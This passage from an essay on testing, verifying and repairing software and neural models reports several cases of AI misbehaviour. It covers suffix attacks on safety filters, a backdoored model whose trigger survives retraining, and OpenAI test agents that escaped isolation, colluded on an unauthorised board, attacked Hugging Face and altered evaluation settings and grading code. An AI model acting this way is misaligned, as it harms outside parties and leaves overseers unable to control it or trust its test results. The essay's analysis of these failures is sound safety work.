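With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values. The guarantee therefore covers a change of almost 0.64 to a single value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all 150,528 values in a typical picture change equally, it covers a change of only about 0.0017 to each, which is less than half of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The guarantee is mathematically exact, but it leaves out many changes that a person would barely notice.

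Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of test images from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand categories, against changes of size up to 0.5. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and others raised this to 71% by first cleaning each noisy copy with an image-generating model. That model and the classifier together had more than 800 million weights, several times as many as the largest network in the 2025 competition. Testers can only estimate p by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at one in 1,000. Each certificate took about 100,000 runs of the network.

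A similar idea works against one kind of attack on text, although text has no mild noise that leaves a sentence intact. Attackers sometimes add meaningless words to the end of a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed a system that checks the full prompt, then versions with the last word removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added 20 words or fewer, one of these versions is the original request, so the system blocks every such attack on a request that the filter would have caught without the extra words. The proof does not cover whether the filter recognises harm in the first place, and checking 21 versions creates more chances of a false alarm.

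### Undecidable programs and finite networks

In theory, networks should be easier to prove things about than programs. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it would ever switch off the brakes. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and switches off the brakes only if the answer is "never". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable, and the same is true of almost any question about what programs do.

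A fixed network of the usual kind performs the same finite list of operations on every input and then stops. Whether any input makes it fail is hard to determine but decidable, because a tool could in principle work through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs and always reach an answer.

The record of actual proofs nevertheless favors hand-written software, and undecidability explains little of it. The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but engineers need a proof about only one program, and they can write that program with the proof in mind. Real computers also have limited memory, so the properties of their programs are decidable in principle, though even one kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, too many to check one by one. In practice, software is easier to prove correct mainly because a programmer usually has a reason to believe each part of the code is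 right, and a proof can follow that reasoning. Training sets a learned model's weights without any such reasoning for a proof to follow.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied very small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. One proof tried every possible list. Others used what the researchers had learned about how the network compares numbers. These were much shorter but usually proved a lower accuracy, and raising it while keeping the proofs short required a more exact understanding of the network. Gross and Agrawal later worked on the proofs for the 123 libraries, and the difference in scale between the two projects shows how far proofs about networks lag behind proofs about software. AI has reduced the work of writing proofs, but for networks the bigger obstacle is that nobody knows a short argument to write down.

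The theoretical advantage of networks also disappears when a model runs in a loop with tools. An AI agent can write notes to a file, read them back, run programs and continue for as long as its task lasts. With unlimited steps and storage, such a system can imitate any program, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will ever delete a certain file. In practice, a proof about 1,000 steps would have to account for everything the tools might return, including web pages and messages from other people.

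### Proofs around a model that nobody can verify

A proof about the code around a model can leave the model's behaviour completely open. For the delivery robot that can't exceed walking pace, the limit could be one line of code that caps the network's requested speed x at 1.4 metres per second:

speed = min(x, 1.4).

The result is never above 1.4, whatever x is. Even this proof depends on describing the machine correctly. A faulty network can produce a special value called "not a number", and checking whether that value is above 1.4 always gives false. If the programmer wrote the limit as "if x is above 1.4, use 1.4, otherwise use x", the value would therefore reach the motor. A proof would reveal this only if it covered the machine's own arithmetic rather than just ordinary numbers.

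The security proofs for seL4 work the same way on a larger scale. They assume nothing about the applications that run on the kernel, so they hold even if one of them is a neural network that behaves as badly as possible.

Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only reliable way to control AI systems more capable than people. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI system find the proof and then check it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out what guaranteeing safety this way would require. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system's actions meet the specification according to the world model.

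Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats people most want to exclude are physical and biological. Proving that a DNA-synthesis machine can never make anything dangerous would require a model that predicts what any DNA sequence would do inside a human body. No such model exists, and no one can measure the exact condition of a particular body at a particular moment. Harm that depends on people's decisions, such as a chatbot's effect on someone who is ill, is even harder to express as an equation.

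Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to include its own uncertainty, and they accept a proof that the probability of harm stays below a limit rather than a proof that harm is impossible. This answers the complaint that models are imprecise, but if a model leaves out a cause altogether, such as the lorry's spray, the calculated limit is wrong. They also expect AI to help build the models, and the proofs of 2026 make that part of the plan look more realistic than it did when they wrote. But those proofs concern processors, whose behaviour engineers designed and documented.

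For now, most of the guarantees engineers can obtain are about the limits a machine places on its model's actions. They can prove that a delivery robot never exceeds walking pace, but not that it will never roll into a cyclist's path, because that depends on conditions in the street.

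## Whether a repair holds

Proofs cover only a small part of what most systems do, so engineers still depend on finding and repairing failures. A repair has to remove the failure, and preferably others with the same cause, without adding a worse one.

### Patches and regression tests

In the braking program, an engineer can change one line so that the car also brakes when the radar reports 9,999. The engineer then saves the input that exposed the fault as a regression test, which runs automatically after every later change. If someone accidentally undoes the repair five years later, the test will fail the same day.

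AI bug-finding tools make these tests easy to produce. The agents that Mozilla ran on Firefox wrote a reproducible test case for each bug, so engineers had a test for the patch before they wrote it. In spring 2026 Mozilla also planned to have its AI system examine each patch as programmers submitted it.

But a safeguard may cover only the case its programmer had in mind. Firefox limited how many table rows a cell could span, because it stored the number in 16 bits, which can't hold anything above 65,535. In HTML, however, a span of 0 makes the cell continue to the end of its part of the table. Mythos Preview found that such a cell got past the limit in a table with more than 65,535 rows, a fault that fuzzers had missed for years.

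A patch can also cause a new failure. Suppose the radar sends 9,999 both when it loses its signal and when the road ahead is empty. The patched car will brake on every empty motorway. The regression test still passes, and the proof that the car always brakes at 9,999 is still valid, because nobody wrote down that the car should keep moving on a clear road.

Patching can reduce the number of faults even if it occasionally introduces new ones. If one patch in ten introduces a new fault, fixing 100 faults and the new ones takes about 111 patches, because the first 100 patches add ten faults and the next ten add one. This calculation counts all faults equally, but a patch for a minor flaw can cause a major outage.

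### Frozen prototypes

Engineers can sometimes change a design so that a whole class of attack stops working. Parts of Firefox are written in JavaScript, a language in which objects can inherit properties from shared objects called prototypes. If an object has no property named "allowed", the program looks for one in the object's prototype. An attacker who can add "allowed = yes" to the prototype may change the behaviour of every object that inherits from it. This technique, called prototype pollution, made repeated escapes from Firefox's sandbox possible until Mozilla stopped them with a design change.

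The change froze these prototypes by default, so code can't alter them. The AI agents' failed attempts at this route are better evidence that the repair holds than a passed regression test, because the agents were looking for new ways to use the technique, whereas a regression test repeats a saved attack.

The change left other routes open. Mozilla's AI search also found a gap in RLBox, which isolates third-party libraries within Firefox. The code that checks values leaving an isolated library had missed a case. Here too, correcting the shared check once should protect every library that depends on it.

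### Patching and the outages of November 2026

Several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026, while companies were hurrying to patch vulnerabilities that AI tools were finding. Security patching is the stated cause of only one of the outages.

An outage at the US National Security Agency disrupted its internal network for classified messages for three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as saying that patching caused some systems to "not come back up". The patches were for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that several sources also blamed the PHP patches. AI had helped to find the vulnerabilities that the patches were meant to fix.

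Microsoft's outage also began with a repair, though not necessarily a security patch. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) traces it to a defect in a July update. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect affected a Windows configuration used by its Exchange email service. It caused the outage only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, yet about four months of use had not exposed the defect. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) describes the bug as one that had appeared before, so Microsoft may have missed a chance to prevent the failure.

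*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft denied that AI played any role and did not explain what the original network fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, but the article reports no connection to a patch. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack, and the administration saw no sign that the outages were linked.

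These outages show that a repair can disable an important system, sometimes months later, but not that the rush to patch AI-discovered flaws caused all of them. Delaying patches is also risky. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use language models to work out which vulnerability a patch repairs, and then exploit it. Once a company publishes a patch, machines that haven't installed it may therefore be in more danger than before.

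### Training against the worst case

The usual repair for a neural network is adversarial training, which *AdaGAT* (2025) presents as a min-max problem. For pictures x with correct labels y, the aim is to find the weights w that achieve

min over w of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_w is the network with weights w, δ is a change to the picture, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss. The inner maximum is a tester's search for the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered pictures. In practice, the program attacks a batch of pictures, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered versions, and repeats this with the next batch, so each attack targets the latest version of the network.

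The program rarely finds the true maximum, so training reduces only the largest loss the search finds. Training may even favour networks on which the search gets stuck, which would hide failures without removing them. The formula also doesn't penalise failures outside S.

The simplified braking network shows how training can make those other failures worse. It had 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02. Changing each input by 0.01 lowered one photograph's score from 1.5 to −0.5, below the braking threshold of zero.

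Suppose adversarial training produces a network that uses only 1,000 of the inputs, with weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and gives the same photograph a score of 1.2. The attack now lowers the score by

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5,

which leaves 0.7, and the car brakes. But now suppose a small sticker changes 30 of those inputs by 1, the full range between black and white, in the worst direction. In the original network this lowers the score by 30 × 0.02 = 0.6, to 0.9, and the car still brakes. In the retrained network it lowers the score by 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, to −0.3, and the car doesn't brake. The training removed the failure it targeted and made the car more vulnerable to stickers.

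### Robust image models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table lists the most robust model for each of three image datasets when an attacker can change every pixel slightly. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model without attack |
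|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 record holder gets about one picture in four wrong under attack, and it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary model. Some of this difference comes from the models' designs. The robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so developers might do better now.

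A perfect score under attack isn't a realistic target. In a small test for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people gave the original label to only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, because the attack had changed some so much that the label no longer fitted. The record score is therefore about 15 points below human performance. The study estimated that closing the gap with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips.

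Even a network that withstands these attacks may not sort pictures as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examined 21 robust ImageNet classifiers.

### Redwood's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried adversarial training on text without restricting the attacker to small changes. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character, and a missed injury stood in for a catastrophe.

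The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages based on fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but received an injury score below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks. In the third, contractors used a tool that used the gradient to highlight the words that most influenced the score. Clicking a word listed replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples, and the researchers trained a new classifier after each one.

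With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The time roughly doubled in both cases, which is a modest gain for a system that is supposed to prevent catastrophes. At these rates, 100 hours of attacks with the tool would find about 230 failures in the final classifier, compared with 460 in the original.

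The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In about 100,000 new passages, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Both missed so few largely because the researchers had hand-picked a very strict threshold, blocking any passage that scored above about 0.002. The filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but raters judged the filtered continuations about as good as unfiltered ones.

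The repairs carried over to some attacks outside the training data, since the final classifier resisted most of the passages that had fooled earlier versions. Passages that fooled the final classifier also tended to fool the earlier ones, so Ziegler and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining failures were old ones, not side effects of retraining.

The researchers later said that their first announcement had been too positive. One of them had used the tool to write, in about 40 minutes, a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury. The contractors had mostly supplied borderline cases, so the classifier had seen few examples this blatant. The researchers also suspected that it had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would make it look more robust than it was. They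 did not conclude that adversarial training can't work, because their classifier was small and they had seldom updated it during the attacks.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won, so testers don't need people to judge failures. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any person. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This worked because KataGo wrongly evaluated the ring as safe, and it could work even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

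KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that exposed the fault. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the repaired program defended well against the original adversary, which had won 97% of its games against a 2022 version. They then trained new adversaries, one of which used a different kind of ring and won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. Another used an unrelated attack that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and it won 91% of its games when KataGo searched less deeply. Training this second adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, but a further ring attack beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games.

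Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of repair, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the repaired KataGo. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% as much computing, beat it in 81% of games. A Go program built on a different type of network, a vision transformer, still had the weakness.

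The repairs made the final version harder to beat than the original when it searched deeply. But most of the new attacks still used a ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it, and people find all the variants easy to answer. The researchers could describe the fault in one sentence and produce as many examples as they liked, yet training didn't remove it. If a hand-written Go program had a faulty routine for judging rings, a programmer could correct it for rings of every size. But nobody has written a program by hand that plays Go nearly as well as KataGo.

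### One update, many failures

Retraining can also correct many failures that nobody has found. The network that holds the CIFAR-10 robustness record correctly classifies three-quarters of the test pictures under attack, although it wasn't trained on them. An ordinary network gets almost none of them right under the same attack, and no programmer could write a separate patch for each failure.

Models that accept both pictures and text show a similar benefit. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested three related models on pictures altered to mislead them. The model without adversarial training averaged 1.0 across four tests of describing pictures and answering questions about them, and the models with more adversarial training did much better.

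A small amount of training can change a language model's behavior much more broadly than developers intend. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. Researchers at OpenAI later found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could reverse this kind of damage. The repair had broad effects, but the fault came from brief, deliberate training and may have been unusually easy to undo.

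Other repairs to language models have been narrower or harder to assess. Hubinger and colleagues retrained a model to stop printing a hostile phrase, but it still printed the phrase when the original marker was present. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, but this may be because the repair was broad or because the newer models are better at recognising tests.

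Programmers can also correct many failures at once, as Mozilla did by freezing prototypes. Its engineers could then name the exact operation they had blocked and check the code that blocked it. After retraining a network, engineers can rerun every saved failure, but passing those tests is weak evidence that the network handles similar inputs correctly. To learn how far the repair extends, they need attacks that were not used in the retraining, like the separately trained adversaries that beat KataGo.

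## What incident records show

After a serious failure, investigators can often work out which test would have exposed it. Hindsight makes the fault look easier to find than it was, because anyone who knows about a fault can design a test for it. It is harder to tell whether a tester who didn't know about the fault would have had a good reason to run that test.

### Error handlers that nobody had run

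*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. Developers had rated every failure as serious, and 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access to the system or lost their data.

Of those 48 failures, 44 began with an error that the software had detected and should have survived, such as a machine that stopped responding. Faults in the error handler, the code that runs when an error is detected, turned these errors into catastrophes. Only a quarter of the less severe failures involved faulty error handling.

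Many of the mistakes in error handlers were basic. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it. One handler contained a logging line and the comment "TODO", and left jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 machines after a rare restart. Mistakes that a reader could spot without understanding the system caused 35% of the catastrophic failures. In another 23%, the handler had a fault that running it once would have revealed. Yuan and colleagues therefore conclude that simple tests of error handlers could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

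Testers can look for error-handling bugs before a failure, because they can list the error handlers in source code and force each one to run without knowing which are faulty. Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program to search for the crudest error-handling mistakes. In nine systems that already used other bug-finding tools, it found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these by publication. A neural network has no comparable list of parts that run only when something goes wrong.

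A unit test, a short program that checks one part of a system by itself, could reproduce 77% of all 198 failures. Nearly all the failures needed no more than three machines. But reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding an unknown one, because most of the failures needed at least two events, usually in a particular order. With 50 kinds of event, there are 125,000 possible sequences of three, even without considering which file or machine each event affects. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from an error handler and working backwards to the events that trigger it.

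The sample excludes every fault that developers caught before release, so it can't show how well their testing worked overall. It also covers only established data systems, where a catastrophe means an outage or lost data rather than a death.

### Counting deaths

In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1996) reprints his 1994 attempt to count everyone killed in computer-related accidents up to the end of 1992. He estimated 1,100 deaths, give or take 1,000. He attributed more than 90% of them to the way people and computers interacted, about 4% to physical causes such as electrical interference, and about 3% to software errors.

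The largest group includes the 290 people killed when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter, although the ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing. Testing the software alone would probably have found nothing wrong, but a realistic exercise might have shown that a crew under pressure could misread the display.

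The 3% amounts to about 30 deaths, 28 of them from one event. In February 1991, an American Patriot battery failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a warehouse where soldiers were living in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's software represented time with an error of 0.0001%. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Corrected software arrived the next day.

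An endurance test of a few days would have exposed the drift. The fault lay partly in the code and partly in the designers' outdated assumption that crews would move the battery often and run it for only a few hours at a time.

MacKenzie's percentages depend heavily on a few large accidents. If the Scud had missed the warehouse, software errors would have accounted for less than 1% of the deaths, even though the code would have had the same fault.

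### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray setting used a much stronger beam, which was safe only when a turntable had moved the right equipment between the beam and the patient. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that hospitals installed eleven machines and that six patients are known to have received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

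In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The software could miss a correction made during the eight seconds or so it took to set the machine's magnets. Another part of the program detected the correction and moved the turntable, which left the machine set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. The patient should have received 180 rads but got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000, based on later simulations. He died five months after the treatment.

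The manufacturer's engineers ran the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the fault. The hospital put it back into service, and four days later the same operator made the same quick correction with another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist then practiced with the operator until they could type fast enough to trigger the fault.

Random testing would probably have found the Therac-25 bug sooner. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same bug, and the one at the University of Chicago blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. The students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, so their input resembled a fuzzer's. Leveson and Turner explain that nobody was hurt because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off. The blown fuses could have served as a test oracle, but for years nobody connected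 them with a software fault.

The manufacturer had left most of these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. A different bug caused the January 1987 overdose. A counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, and the program skipped a check of the turntable's position whenever the counter was zero.

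Testers could have found that bug by running the routine several hundred times with the turntable in the wrong place. But Leveson and Turner quote an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who doubted that testing would ever find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment. The FDA insisted on hardware that would stop the beam whatever the software did.

### Ariane 5

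Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in the requirements. The European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996, fits the more common pattern.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a guidance unit whose software came from Ariane 4. In a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format with a smaller range. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number became too large. The unit then shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a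 twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read an error report as flight data and swung the engines to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

Engineers had identified seven numbers that might cause this kind of error and protected the conversion of four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, believing those values would stay within range. Nobody appears to have checked that assumption against Ariane 5's planned flight path, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

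The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. Engineers had simulated many complete flights, but with a software stand-in for the guidance units. After the accident, a simulation with the actual unit software and flight path reproduced the failure. A tester could have run that test by following the rule that a part should be tested under the conditions in which it will be used, without suspecting a problem with number formats. Attempting a proof might also have helped, because the engineers would have had to state the highest velocity the software could receive as input.

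### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

Falcon contains machine learning models, but the failure was in conventional code. The update was a set of patterns for recognising attacks, which a C++ program compared with activity on the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of pattern had 21 fields, but the program received only 20 values to compare them with. In earlier patterns the last field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new patterns required a specific value in that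 field, so the program read past the end of its list. This crashed the whole computer because the program ran in the core of the operating system.

The company had run manual tests, automated tests and a stress test, but the last two used wildcards. Another program checked each update before release, but it was also written to expect 21 values, so it contained the same mistake it was supposed to catch.

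Once the update arrived, the failure was common enough that loading the new file on one test computer and waiting for the relevant kind of activity would have exposed it. Trying a specific value in each of the 21 fields would have exposed it months earlier, when CrowdStrike first introduced this type of pattern. CrowdStrike has since added such tests and fuzzed the code that handles these patterns. It has also begun releasing updates to small groups of machines first, which would have limited the damage even if every test had missed the fault.

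### A driverless test car in Arizona

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was then about 110 metres from her and could have stopped in about 30 metres.

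The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the program discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and when the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited a second before braking, a delay the designers had added to prevent needless emergency stops.

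The unstable classifications probably came from a learned model, but hand-written rules turned them into a fatal error. A better tracking program would have kept the pedestrian's earlier positions and detected her movement, however it classified her. The investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's weak safety procedures.

A track test using a dummy with a bicycle would probably have exposed the failure, and people cross roads away from crossings every day. Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software, which began braking more than four seconds before the time of the collision.

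### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company says there were no collisions or injuries.

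Engineers can't tell from the cars' behaviour alone which part was at fault. A car might enter a closed lane because its vision model failed to detect the cones, because its map showed the lane as open, or because its planning code gave the map priority over the cameras. They can find the cause by replaying the recorded data and correcting one part at a time. If the car stops in the replay when they mark the cones by hand, the vision model was at fault. If it keeps driving, the fault is later in the system.

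A simulator could present thousands of road closures, with cones and police cars in different positions. Road works are predictable enough that any tester would include them. A patrol car deliberately holding back traffic is less common, and a tester would have to think of it or find it in records of ordinary driving.

Waymo also issued two safety recalls in November. It had found the fault behind one of them but did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

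### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

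The agents were willing to attack a real company because of their training, so part of the fault lay in the weights. Conventional software should have isolated the agents and made that willingness harmless, but it failed. People had also decided to run a very large number of agents with inadequate barriers. California, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the attack was foreseeable.

A test of single agents could easily have missed this. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting an attack, and others join in once one has started. In 100 separate runs with one agent each, there is a 90% chance that no attack starts. With 1,200 agents running together, there is a 70% chance that at least one agent starts an attack. Testers would have needed to run many agents at once in a copy of the environment with no connection to real systems. They could also have tested the isolation separately,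 by assuming that the agents would try to get out and asking security experts to try to get out themselves.

The attack happened during a stress test, as did Mythos 5's attempt that month to get malicious code into a stranger's project. OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), says five agents also reached the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Testers can't trust a test's results if the system being tested can read or alter whatever determines whether it passes.

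### Where the faults lay

| Incident | Location of the faults | Test that would probably have exposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Code, organisation | Random corrections at different typing speeds, and hundreds of repeated set-ups |
| Patriot, 1991 | Code, requirement | Several days of continuous running |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | Requirement, code | Ground simulation with the real guidance software and the planned flight path |
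| Uber, 2018 | Probably weights; code, requirement, organisation | A dummy pushing a bicycle across a test track |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Code, organisation | Loading the update on one computer |
| OpenAI agents, 2026 | Weights, code, organisation | Many agents together in a sealed copy of the environment |
| Waymo freeways, 2026 | Unclear from the cars' behaviour | Simulated closures and police roadblocks |

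The organisations had left out simple tests, most of which follow from ordinary rules, such as testing a part under the conditions of real use or trying every field. None of these tests needs a gradient, an equation solver or a mathematical proof, so the main technical advantages that people claim for networks or for source code would have made little difference in these cases.

However, these cases may be famous partly because their lessons are easy to explain. A failure that only an extraordinary search could have found would make a less memorable story. Investigators also find it easier to identify a missing test when the fault is a line of code or an omitted requirement. If a network misjudges one unusual scene, they can add that scene to the tests but may not be able to say what general rule the testers broke.

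### Why counting incidents doesn't settle it

Hand-written software has caused far more recorded accidents than learned models, but it has run on far more machines for far longer. Suppose hand-written controllers run for ten billion hours and cause 100 deaths, while learned controllers run for ten million hours and cause one. The hand-written controllers cause 100 times as many deaths, but a tenth as many per hour. Even the rates wouldn't be comparable if one kind operated lifts and the other drove cars in city traffic.

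Software's share of failures also depends on whether one counts recalls or recalled devices. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites an FDA study that attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls, or 7.7%, to faulty software. But software problems accounted for 41% of the pacemakers and implanted defibrillators recalled between 1990 and 2000. One software fault can affect every unit of a model, so software may cause a small share of recalls but a large share of recalled devices.

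Many failures never enter the records. The National Research Council cites a survey of more than 1,000 medical device failures, of which only about 1% had reached the FDA. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) notes that computer failures in industry become public only when they are of general interest. By contrast, companies that operate driverless cars in the United States have had to report many of their crashes to the federal road safety regulator since 2021. The statistics for learned systems may therefore include minor collisions that nobody would record if they involved an ordinary car.

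Incidents are also hard to classify when one product contains both kinds of software. The Uber crash could count as a failure of a learned model, of hand-written code, or of both. If investigators blame the network whenever a product contains one, they will count many faults in the surrounding code as failures of learned models.

Waymo's safety record avoids some of these problems because it includes miles driven as well as crashes. The company compared its crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. It found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries.

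Waymo made this comparison itself, and the result depends on how well the estimate for human drivers matches the places and roads where Waymo operates. The comparison is much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths, because at the average American rate human drivers would have had only about three fatalities over that distance. It doesn't count the freeway incidents because nobody was hurt, although a car that drives into a construction zone could easily kill someone.

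Even a perfect comparison with human drivers wouldn't show whether learned models are easier to test than hand-written software. For that, researchers would need two systems that do the same job, one learned and one hand-written, with similar exposure and testing effort. They would have to count both the serious failures that testers found before release and the ones they missed, but public incident records include only the ones they missed.

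## Where limited human effort should go

Which part of a product a team should spend its limited hours on depends on how much harm each part could do, as well as on how easy it is to test. A sensible rule is to spend the next hour where it removes the most expected loss, which is the probability of each possible failure times the harm it would do, added up over all the failures.

### Forty hours of expert time

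Suppose a company has 40 hours of expert time before it releases a product that contains both conventional code and a learned model. It estimates the expected loss from faults in the code at 100, in whatever unit it uses for harm, and the expected loss from the model at 60. Work on the code pays off quickly. After h hours, the loss that remains there is

100 × exp(−h/20),

so 20 hours reduce it to about 37. Work on the model is slower, and after m hours the loss that remains there is

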